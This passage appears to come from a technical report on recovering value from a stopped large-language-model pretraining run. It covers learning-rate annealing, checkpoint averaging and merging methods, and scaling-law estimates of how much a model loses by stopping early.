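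A decay that keeps the learning rate high for longer lets each model move further, so the models end up in different places, with lower bias but higher variance. A quick drop makes the models more similar but leaves them in a worse region. The best decay shapes balance bias and variance.

The square-root decay was among the best, and a shape that Dremov and colleagues call "lowered linear" did as well or slightly better. The lowered linear shape immediately cuts the rate to 70% of its peak, then lowers it linearly. The table compares these two with the plain linear decay and the formula that Wen and colleagues use. The last row gives the sum of the learning rates over the branch, expressed as a number of steps at the peak rate.

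| Point in the decay | Linear | 1−√ | Lowered linear, 70% | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| One quarter | 75% | 50% | 53% | 31% |
| Halfway | 50% | 29% | 35% | 18% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Sum, in peak-rate steps | 0.50 S | 0.33 S | 0.35 S | 0.26 S |

The two best shapes in the experiment have almost the same sum. Dremov and colleagues similarly conclude from their own plots that there is nothing special about the square root. A developer finishing a stopped run doesn't need to find one exact curve, only to avoid keeping the learning rate high too long or dropping it too fast.

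The optimizer's settings during annealing mattered about as much as the shape. Dremov and colleagues consistently got better results with a higher value of $\beta_2$, which controls how far back AdamW's running average of squared gradients reaches. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with a cosine schedule and saw no consistent benefit from raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.99 for the whole run. Because the two teams used different model sizes and changed $\beta_2$ for different parts of training, their results don't settle whether raising it during annealing helps large models.

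Annealing is short enough to try more than once. As Dremov and colleagues note, nobody repeats a whole frontier run to tune its settings, but annealing takes much less compute. Someone with a stopped run can anneal several copies of the same checkpoint with different settings and keep the best.

### Falling rate or better data?

Developers often save their best mathematics, code and question-and-answer text for the annealing phase, so a jump in test scores during annealing can come from the lower learning rate, the better data or both. This matters for a stopped run because anyone with the checkpoint, the computers and ordinary web text can lower the learning rate, but the owner may not have a carefully built dataset ready.

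Lowering the learning rate is enough to reduce the loss, even when the data doesn't change. Wen et al. and Dremov et al. both kept the data the same and saw the usual sudden drop. The three early branches of LLM-jp-4 extend this result to test scores and to a model with 8 billion weights. Their data also stayed the same, because all three fell within the first phase of pretraining, when the project used a single data mix.

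The second phase of LLM-jp-4's training nearly separates the effect of the data mix from that of the falling learning rate. The team switched to a mix with more mathematics and code at 6.3 trillion tokens but kept the learning rate high until after 10 trillion. Scores rose gradually after the switch, then sharply when the learning rate fell, with the largest gains on grade-school mathematics problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

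The timing suggests that the falling learning rate caused the jump, but the tasks that improved most are the kind the new data should help with. The model may have learned from that data over trillions of tokens while noise from the high learning rate hid part of the improvement. In that case, both the new data and the falling rate were necessary. Another branch, annealed at the same point but trained on the old mix throughout, would have separated their effects.

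*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers and paid participants trained together over the internet. The main phase used about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, and the annealing phase used only 14.2 billion tokens. By the end of the main phase, the learning rate had followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. For annealing, the team raised it again and quickly lowered it while changing the data. About 27% of the new mix was instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. The remaining 25% was ordinary web text, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

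The team tested the model just before and just after.

| Test | Before annealing | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.2 | 81.6 |
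| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.4 | 80.6 |

MMLU rose by 4.6 points after 1.3% more training, while the average of the other six tests fell by about a quarter of a point. This pattern looks more like an effect of the data than of removing noise from the weights. Instruction data contains many questions with answers, as MMLU does, and the tests whose scores fell most are closer to ordinary web text. Removing noise should help more evenly, and most of the noise should already have gone during the long cosine decay.

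The model is unlikely to have learned many new facts from so few tokens. It may instead have learned to apply what it already knew to exam questions. This is an interpretation, because Lidin and colleagues did not test a falling learning rate with the old data. They also intended the phase to prepare the model for fine-tuning.

The second training stage of Grigorev's full-size model, which has 430 million weights, lowered the learning rate, used stricter quality filters and added 28 billion tokens to the first stage's 29 billion. The average score over five tests rose from 0.461 to 0.522, but because all three changes came together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the learning rate.

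The two causes can also work against each other. Dremov and colleagues repeated Bergsma and colleagues' test of running finished models over their training texts again. They found that the very last texts had left almost no trace, because the learning rate was close to zero when the model trained on them. The best material would therefore be largely wasted in the final steps and has to come in while the rate is still high enough for the model to learn from it.

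### Annealing a run that was not planned for it

WSD makes branching convenient, but annealing needs only a checkpoint. In 2024 Meta annealed a half-trained version of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge the value of new datasets, not to produce a usable model. It added a dataset to the annealing mix and measured how the finished model scored.

Liu and colleagues used a mid-run checkpoint similarly. They trained eight copies of the 8-billion-weight model starting at 3.8 trillion tokens, each for another 210 billion tokens on a different data mix. Adding a large collection of rewritten mathematical web pages was the only change that clearly helped, and they included that collection in the second phase. A large project may therefore create several continuations of its unfinished model for reasons unrelated to stopping the run.

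Halfway through a run on a cosine schedule, the learning rate has already fallen to 55% of its peak, and the developer can lower it from there faster than planned. The "lowered linear" experiments give some reason to expect that this works, because decays that started below the peak rate did as well as decays that started at it. But those experiments only partly match this case, because their rate stayed at its peak until annealing began, while in a cosine run the rate has been falling for a long time.

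That history seems to matter if training continues afterwards. Wen and colleagues compared two cosine cycles with two rounds of WSD-S, and also tried switching schedules halfway. The models that started with WSD-S reached a lower loss in the second half, whichever schedule followed. Wen and colleagues suspect that a long stretch at a low rate makes a model less suitable for further training, in a way that its loss at that point doesn't reflect. If they are right, stopping a run late in a cosine schedule can still yield a good model, but that model is a poorer starting point for further training.

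The Covenant-72B team departed far from its training plan. Fewer participants joined than expected, so the run needed more steps to reach its target number of tokens. The team held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps in the middle of the cosine curve, then let it continue downward. Near the end, several measurements stopped improving, and the team lowered a second learning rate, which controls how strongly the participants' combined updates move the shared model. The final model still scored about as well as older models of similar size from ordinary data centres, so the changes did not ruin it, but without a comparison run we can't tell whether they made it worse, or by how much.

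### What developers disclose

Trinity Large followed a schedule close to WSD. Sirovatka and colleagues raised the learning rate over 2,000 steps to a peak of $8 \times 10^{-4}$ for most of the network and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for its input and output layers, which used a different optimizer. In the decay phase, the rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak. The team stopped there instead of at zero so that context extension, the next phase, could start without raising the rate again. During context extension, the rate fell to a twentieth of the peak.

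For the two smaller Trinity models, by contrast, the same team lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, raised it to a tenth of its peak for context extension, and then lowered it to zero again. A model can thus go through annealing more than once before release, and the learning rate is not always lowest at the end of pretraining.

Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens in three data phases, in the proportion 13 to 4 to 3, so the first phase ended at about 11 trillion. TrueBase, the raw checkpoint that Arcee AI released, dates from 10 trillion tokens, before the annealing and before the switch to data mixes with more code and mathematics. A comparison between TrueBase and the completed base model would therefore measure the combined effect of seven trillion more tokens, better data and a lower learning rate.

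Releasing a raw checkpoint also lets others do the fourth step of the procedure themselves. Anyone with enough computing power and suitable text can continue training Arcee AI's TrueBase while lowering the learning rate, and so produce their own finished base model.

Topollai and Choromanska call WSD popular in recent large-scale systems and cite DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese model families with public weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the learning-rate schedules of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether a checkpoint from one of those runs is still at its peak learning rate, partway down a cosine curve, or in the middle of one of several decays. A developer could anneal the checkpoint in any of these cases, but one at the peak rate has the most noise left to remove, and one from the end of a long decay would gain mainly from better data.

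## Can averaging stored checkpoints replace further training?

Annealing requires training text and a cluster to compute gradients. Someone who has lost access to the cluster can still average each weight across several checkpoints from the stopped run, which is called checkpoint averaging or merging. Checkpoints saved close together share nearly all of the run's progress, but each has its own random noise, which partly cancels in the average.

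### Averaging in the two-weight example

In the earlier example, the jitter in the weight $x$ adds about 0.026 to the loss at a learning rate of 0.1. The average of $n$ independent positions has only $1/n$ of the variance of a single one, so the excess loss shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{excess loss of the average} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

Ten independent positions bring it down to 0.0026, almost exactly what a learning rate ten times lower would give.

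Averaging works well only if the positions are far enough apart. Two positions $m$ steps apart have a correlation of $(1-\eta h)^m$, which is 0.9 for consecutive steps and 0.12 for a gap of 20. Averaging ten consecutive positions removes only 27% of the excess, while averaging ten positions spaced 20 steps apart removes 88%.

Spacing the checkpoints out makes the average lag in the other weight, $y$, which is still improving slowly. The checkpoints in an average over the last 180 steps are 90 steps old on average. The table starts from the same 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 as before.

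| After 1,000 steps at 0.1 | Change along $y$ | Noise in $x$ | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.0100 | +0.0263 | +0.0163 |
| Average ten saved positions, 20 steps apart | −0.0091 | +0.0033 | −0.0058 |
| 180 steps of annealing | −0.0102 | +0.0025 | −0.0077 |
| 180 more steps at 0.1, then average | −0.0109 | +0.0033 | −0.0076 |

Averaging and annealing are practically tied when both get the same 180 extra training steps. Averaging only the checkpoints already on disk does a little worse, because the average lags behind the newest weights, but it still gets over nine tenths of the improvement without further training. Most published comparisons give both methods the same extra training, which the owner of a stopped run can't do.

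*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) splits the effect of averaging into the same two parts, noise removed and lag added. The paper tests averaging on small language models whose learning rate had already fallen to 5% of its peak. Replacing the final weights with a plain average of recent checkpoints made the models slightly worse, by 0.0007 bits per byte of text. Moving the weights only 40% of the way toward the average improved the models by 0.0008. With so little noise left to remove, the lag matters more, so averaging should help most with raw checkpoints saved while the learning rate was still constant.

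### Two kinds of average

The plain average gives each of $n$ checkpoints the same weight, $1/n$. The exponential moving average, or EMA, favours recent ones:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

An EMA with $\beta = 0.99$, updated at every step, would leave about 9% of the excess in the one-weight example, according to a formula in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

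Developers usually maintain an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights during training, which requires keeping one more copy of the weights in memory. If nobody did, the owner of a stopped run can apply the same formula to the saved checkpoints, but has little reason to prefer it to the plain average. *Extra-Merge* (2026) compared the two in language-model pretraining and found that the plain average had the lowest and steadiest loss on new text.

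### Turning a decay curve into averaging weights

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, make the link with annealing exact in one respect. Their method, Warmup-Stable and Merge, never lowers the learning rate and merges checkpoints instead. Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be checkpoints in order, $d_i = \theta_i - \theta_{i-1}$ the movement between neighbours, and $c_j$ the share of checkpoint $j$ in the average. Then

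$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_j = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j$$

Averaging checkpoints scales down later weight changes more than earlier ones, much as a falling learning rate would, because later changes are present in fewer of the checkpoints. A plain average of four checkpoints keeps 75%, 50% and 25% of the three successive changes between them, which is a linear decay.

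The formula also works in reverse, giving each checkpoint's share of the average from a decay curve. For any curve that starts at or below 1 and never rises, the shares are $c_k = w_k$, $c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}$ for the checkpoints in between, and $c_0 = 1 - w_1$. The "one minus square root" decay gives four checkpoints shares of 50%, 21%, 16% and 13%, from oldest to newest. The oldest checkpoint gets half the weight because the curve drops quickly at the start. An EMA gives the newest checkpoints the most weight, which corresponds to a learning rate that stays high and falls late.

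That may be why the EMA did worst of the three when Tian and colleagues compared them. Its best average test score was 63.0, against 64.0 for the plain average and 64.1 for the square-root shares. Dremov and colleagues found the same order among real decays.

Merging can't exactly reproduce a falling learning rate, because it rescales movements the run has already made, whereas a run with a falling rate would have visited different weights and computed different updates there. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) prove in *QAM* that no method can fully make up for this. They construct two bowl-shaped losses on which ordinary gradient descent leaves identical checkpoints, gradients and loss values, but runs with smaller steps would end in different places. The difference shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it matters less when the model moves little between checkpoints.

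### What the WSM experiment compared

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group and Renmin University, tested the method on a model with 16.3 billion weights, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. They started from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and trained two branches for another 400 billion tokens on the same high-quality annealing data. They lowered the learning rate in one branch, as in WSD, and in the other they kept it constant and merged checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens.

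The merged model scored 2.7 percentage points higher on MATH (competition mathematics), 2.4 points higher on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 2.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro, which are relative gains of 3.5%, 2.9% and 5.5%. The average over all tests rose by 1.3 points. An advantage of similar size remained after supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison is fair on data, but the result is less general than it sounds. Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average score from each branch, and merging offers more candidates because every window length gives another model. The merged model also had a higher loss (0.697 against 0.675), which they interpret, together with its better scores, as a sign of better generalization.

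Another possibility is that the constant-rate branch learned more from the good data because its learning rate never approached zero. The abstract of *WSM* on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, does link the gains to the high-quality annealing data. On ordinary pretraining data, merging mostly only matched annealing. At several points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, Tian and colleagues merged four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens, and the results closely followed those of real 100-billion-token decays. These tests are closer to the situation after a sudden stop, and even a lag of 100 billion tokens is at most 5% of a run that long.

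The span of training covered by the merged checkpoints mattered more than their number. Within a fixed span of 80 billion tokens, average scores were as follows.

| Checkpoints merged | Interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5B tokens | 63.63 |
| 8 | 10B tokens | 63.78 |
| 4 | 20B tokens | 63.36 |
| 2 | 40B tokens | 62.77 |
| 1 | none | 60.33 |

Averaging two checkpoints recovered most of the gain, and going from four to sixteen added only 0.3 points. Averaging over a longer span corresponds to a longer decay, and as with real decays, the benefit of lengthening it tapered off.

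### How far back to go

In May 2025, two months before *WSM*, the Chinese company ByteDance published *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, which covered models with up to 200 billion weights. Merging checkpoints from the constant stretch raised the HumanEval score of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6, and that of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6.

ByteDance also split a run of the smaller model at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for 250 billion more, one with annealing and one at a constant learning rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch clearly outperformed the annealed model at first and performed about as well as it did later.

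In the study, the best spacing between checkpoints was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-weight model and about 80 billion for the 100-billion-weight one. By the end of training, merging 3 checkpoints scored nearly one point lower than merging 15. Merging can do harm very early in a run. At 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart produced a worse model than the unmerged one, probably because the weights were still changing fast when the oldest checkpoints were saved.

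*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports the largest of these tests on a fully documented run. The model has 120 billion weights and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, with the learning rate falling over the last 5 trillion. While the learning rate was constant, NVIDIA merged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best of the three merges. The best merge scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint, averaged over 12 benchmarks. This lead shrank once the learning rate began to fall and had mostly disappeared by the end of training.

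On a smaller model, NVIDIA again found that merging beat real decays of about 500 billion tokens, but it found no advantage over decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion. Merging therefore substitutes well for a short annealing phase but less well for a long one. NVIDIA still used a 500-billion-token merge as its final base model, even after the full decay. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that merging after annealing brought only small gains in German.

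Merging checkpoints from too far back can severely damage the resulting model. Wang and colleagues merged checkpoints from the constant stretches of two public models, with 3 and 9 billion weights, over spans of up to about 1.5 trillion tokens. They compared the WSM shares with those of their own method, QAM, which favors the middle of the window. QAM gives four checkpoints shares of 9%, 41%, 41% and 9%, while a plain average gives them 25% each. WSM and QAM scored about the same over short spans. Over the longest, WSM scored lower on mathematics, by 9 to 11 points for the smaller model and 33 to 36 points for the larger one. The larger model merged with WSM shares had trouble generating answers at all.

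The model merged using QAM's shares beat the newest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons. Many of these comparisons reuse the same checkpoints and test questions, so their results are far from independent.

### Runs that are ready to stop at any time

If averaging can replace the decay, a developer could train without planning an end point and have a good model at any point. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether one long run with averaging could match the best models trained separately for each of several training lengths. Those separate models used a cosine schedule, with settings tuned for each length.

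They used models with 150 and 300 million weights. The smaller one trained for up to 32 times the "Chinchilla" length of roughly 20 tokens per weight, and the larger one for up to 16 times. The single runs kept the learning rate either constant or falling slowly as

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}}$$

which depends only on the current step $t$ and a fixed number $\alpha$, not on when training will end. Each run maintained an EMA in which a step's influence halved over about 4% of the training so far, so that the averaging window grew with the run.

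Both schedules stayed close to the tuned cosine runs. Meterez and colleagues chose the settings at 4 times the Chinchilla length and did not change them afterwards. For the smaller model, the constant rate gave a loss at most 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run, and the falling rate at most 0.0041 above. For the larger model, both schedules beat cosine at every length from 4 to 16 times Chinchilla. A cosine run planned for the full length did much worse when stopped early.

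Earlier work by Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over a fixed window did not quite match a real learning-rate decay, and the growing window may explain the difference. The experiments are small, however. The longest runs covered about 106 billion tokens, fewer than the K2-Horizon flagship was trained on between two of its milestone checkpoints. They also used no weight decay, which large runs normally use.

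Schedule-free optimizers, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, build the average into training itself. In the simplest version, the optimizer keeps fast-moving weights $z_t$ and their running average $\bar z_t$, and computes each gradient $g$ at a mixture of the two, $m_t$:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)z_t + \beta \bar z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma\, g(m_t), \qquad \bar z_{t+1} = \bar z_t + \frac{z_{t+1}-\bar z_t}{t+1}$$

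The fast weights keep taking large steps of size $\gamma$, while the average, the model people use, becomes steadier as the run gets longer. If such a run stops, the newest average is already as finished as the method can make it, so the owner needs no older checkpoints.

*Training for the Model You Return* (Au and Block, 2026) tests a related method that pulls the live weights toward their EMA. In small GPT-2 pretraining runs, it was competitive with both the schedule-free method and AdamW with the learning rate annealed to zero. K2-Horizon, Trinity Large, LLM-jp-4 and Nemotron 3 Super all used more conventional schedules, so their owners would have had to anneal or merge.

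### Evidence against averaging from image models

Hu and colleagues argue that averaging alone is not enough, at least for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Developers commonly train these models at a constant learning rate and use an EMA of the weights. Hu and colleagues compared that recipe with three alternatives on a 675-million-weight model, measuring image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

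After 400,000 steps, the usual recipe scored 9.21 (lower is better). Annealing without an exponential moving average (EMA) scored 9.49, annealing with an EMA scored 9.12, and a schedule-free optimizer scored 9.05. Annealing on top of the EMA helped at four of the five starting points tested.

They also give a theoretical reason why an average can fall short. The valley in the worked example is symmetrical, so the jitter averages out to the best value. If one side is steeper than the other, the weights spend more time on the gentler side, and their average stays off the valley floor however many positions it includes. Lowering the learning rate shrinks both the jitter and this error.

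That argument isn't specific to images, and language models show some signs of such an error. In the WSM experiment, the merged model had a slightly higher loss than the annealed one. But evidence from language models contradicts the claim that the two methods complement each other. Tian and colleagues tried merging checkpoints from within a decay and, separately, annealing a merged model, and neither beat the ordinary decay. In NVIDIA's run, merging added little by the end of the decay.

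Annealing alone came last in the image results, so they also don't put annealing ahead of averaging. The differences among the best three recipes are small, and the repetitions at 400,000 steps varied only the random sampling of images, not the training. For a language model whose training has stopped, the study gives reason to expect a small remaining error after merging, but little reason to expect merging to fail.

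### After a sudden stop

Suppose again that the K2-Horizon flagship had stopped at step 225,000. Its milestone checkpoints were about 168 billion tokens apart, so the last four would cover about 500 billion tokens, the same as NVIDIA's longest window. Ten would cover 1.5 trillion, about the span over which the WSM shares failed at mathematics. Any newer checkpoints that had not yet expired would help fill the gaps.

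Averaging checkpoints takes trivial computation compared with training. Four sets of weights come to about 3 TB, which a disk can read in under an hour at 1 GB per second. A program can average them piece by piece on one ordinary server. Averaging needs no gradients, optimizer state, training data or training cluster, so whether a stop order would prevent it depends on the order's wording. Choosing between several merges takes more hardware, because each candidate has to be tested, but a few machines are still enough.

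The method depends on which checkpoints the owner kept. With only one checkpoint there is nothing to average, and annealing is the only way to remove the noise. The average should exclude checkpoints from around a loss spike. Merging also can't add the better data that developers often save for annealing, so a model merged from the middle of pretraining reflects only the data the run had already used.

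A merged model can still be annealed later. When Tian and colleagues annealed one, it was ahead of the usual branch at first and level with it by the end. ByteDance similarly found that further training from a merged model ended up about as good as training from the latest checkpoint. An owner who loses the cluster can therefore use the merged model immediately, then anneal it or the raw checkpoint if a cluster becomes available.

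## How strong is a model stopped early, and what does finishing it cost?

Annealing and averaging remove noise from the weights, but they can't replace the training that a stopped run missed. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on, give a rough estimate of how much that training would have lowered the loss. By this estimate, a frontier-sized model stopped halfway and then annealed has a loss only about 0.01 higher than the finished model would have had. That difference is equivalent to about five months of growth in frontier computing power. The annealing could take from a day to a few weeks on a very large cluster.

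### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The third is the extra loss from its limited training, and it is the only term that stopping early changes.

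The formula describes models that have finished their learning-rate schedules. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't work for a schedule that stops early. For a stopped run, it therefore gives the loss after annealing, assuming that an annealed branch of a long run is as good as a run planned for the shorter length. Meterez and colleagues tested this assumption on their two small models by annealing branches of one long run at several lengths, and the branches stayed close to separately tuned cosine runs.

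There are two versions of the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). When they refitted the formula, they got a clearly better match. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fit was worse because a poorly scaled setting had made their fitting program stop too soon.

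| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

### Stopping at a quarter, half and three quarters

Suppose a pretraining run uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), about what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Newer frontier runs may well be larger. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total compute is $C \approx 6ND$ for a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens. With that much compute, a model with 2 trillion weights could train on about 41.7 trillion tokens, or 21 tokens per weight, which is close to the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

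| Share of planned tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Above the full run | Loss, 2024 constants | Above the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8010 | 0.0262 | 1.8787 | 0.0144 |
| 50% | 1.7866 | 0.0118 | 1.8706 | 0.0063 |
| 75% | 1.7794 | 0.0046 | 1.8667 | 0.0024 |
| 100% | 1.7748 | | 1.8643 | |

Finishing a half-trained model only slightly raises the typical probability it gives the correct next token, from 16.8% to 17.0% with the 2022 constants and from 15.4% to 15.5% with the 2024 constants.

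The shares in the table include the annealing tokens. If the run stops at half of the full run's tokens and annealing adds 10% of the tokens used so far, the model ends at 55%, and the gap to the full run shrinks to about 0.010 or 0.005.

The penalty for stopping at half is almost twice as high with the 2022 constants as with the 2024 ones. Rounding also affects the estimate, and the values printed in the 2022 paper, with $\beta$ rounded to 0.28, give 0.014. The lower 2024 estimate is more credible because it comes from the better fit and a third set of constants also supports it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted that set to results on C4, a public collection of web text, and it gives 0.0065.

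Even the better estimate is only a rough guide at this scale. One of the two sets of experiments behind the formula went no higher than $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the example run is about 170,000 times larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Besiroglu and colleagues give the constant $B$ a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. The formula was made for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but many recent large models use only some of them.

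### Too large for its training

Someone who had planned to use only half the computing would have trained a smaller model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best size by fixing $C$ and finding where the loss stops falling as $N$ changes. The best ratio of tokens to weights is then

$$\frac{D}{N} \propto C^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly depends on the compute budget. A model designed for half the compute should therefore have about 29% fewer weights and train on about 29% fewer tokens. A run stopped halfway has all of the weights but half the tokens, so its ratio falls from 21 to about 10. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models with a ratio below 20 undertrained and puts GPT-3 and Gopher, two early large models, at only 1 to 2.

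This mismatch raises the loss only slightly. With the 2024 constants, the best model for $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would have 1.6 trillion weights and a loss of 1.8705, and the stopped model reaches 1.8706. A quarter of the way through the run, the stopped model's loss is 0.0012 above that of the best model for the same compute, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute. The gaps are small because, near the best size, the benefit of more weights almost offsets the harm from too few tokens.

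The 2022 constants give a larger gap, 0.005 after half the run and 0.010 after a quarter. But under those constants, 2 trillion weights is more than twice the best size even for the full run. As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, the constants also imply around 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

The more lasting disadvantage is that the model takes almost a quarter more compute to generate each token than the smaller model does.

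Many developers train small models for much longer than this formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Stopping such a run early brings it closer to the most efficient use of training compute. The 8-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 model had seen about 260 tokens per weight by the end of its first annealed branch and about 1,300 by the end of pretraining.

### Months of growth in computing

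Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in frontier training compute at 5 times a year. If a developer completes a fraction $f$ of a run and training compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the model lags by

$$\text{months} = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g}$$

At $g = 5$, a run stopped halfway has used as much compute as a frontier run from 5.2 months earlier. The lag is 2.1 months for a run stopped at three quarters and 10.3 months for one stopped at a quarter. Adjusting for the model being too large for the amount of training it has received doesn't visibly change the halfway lag with the 2024 constants, but raises it to about 6.5 months with the 2022 constants.

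The growth rate matters more than the choice of constants.

| Growth per year | Basis | Lag of a run stopped at half |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | top of Epoch AI's 90% range | 4.6 months |
| 5× | Epoch AI's central estimate | 5.2 months |
| 4× | bottom of the range | 6.0 months |
| 3.6× | 5×, if runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months |
| 2.5× | growth in the computing power of new AI chips | 9.1 months |

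The slower rates could soon apply. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them further would make little economic sense. Developers could use more chips to compensate once runs stop lengthening. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year, and the top laboratories have outpaced that by taking a growing share of it. Epoch AI warns that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on chip production.

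The conversion also assumes that the run was at the frontier, and it counts only computing. Developers also improve their methods and data, and a stopped run already uses the latest ones, so it would be less than five months behind in overall capability, provided its owner completes the later training stages.

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough upper limit on the capability lost by stopping early. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so 5.2 months of progress correspond to 6 points. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Stopping a run like that halfway would lower its score by fewer than 6 points if some of the rise in the best score comes from better methods, as it almost certainly does.

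### Predicting the result before annealing

The Chinchilla law doesn't use the learning rate, so it can't tell a developer how much a particular checkpoint will improve during annealing. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula that can:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

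The constants differ from those in the Chinchilla law, although some of the letters are the same. $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates up to step $s$ and measures progress. $S_2$ measures annealing and grows whenever the learning rate falls. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value Tissue and colleagues used, a cut in the learning rate keeps lowering the loss for a few thousand steps.

Their fit for a model with 594 million weights was $L_0 = 2.628$, $A = 0.429$, $\alpha = 0.550$ and $C = 0.411$. Suppose training stops after 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Then $S_1 = 4$ and $S_2 = 0$, so the raw checkpoint has a loss of 2.828. Annealing the learning rate linearly to zero over 4,000 more steps raises $S_1$ to 4.4 and $S_2$ to 0.151, and the loss falls to 2.756. Most of the drop, 0.062 out of 0.072, comes from the annealing term.

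If the rate had stayed constant for those 4,000 steps, the loss would have been 2.809. Reaching 2.756 at the constant rate would have taken about 45,000 steps, so the raw loss makes the run look about half as far along as it is.

By the same formula, doubling the length of the whole run, including annealing, would lower the loss by another 0.07. For this small model, annealing therefore lowers the loss about as much as doubling the run would. In a frontier run, annealing may lower it more than doubling would. By the Chinchilla law, the second half of the example run lowers the loss by only about 0.01, and Tissue and colleagues found that annealing lowers the loss more in larger models.

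Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps and used it to predict the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%. At a loss of 1.87, that is about 0.004, more than half the gap that the 2024 constants give between the half-trained model and the fully trained one. The formula is therefore accurate enough to show that annealing will help a lot, but less useful for deciding exactly when to stop.

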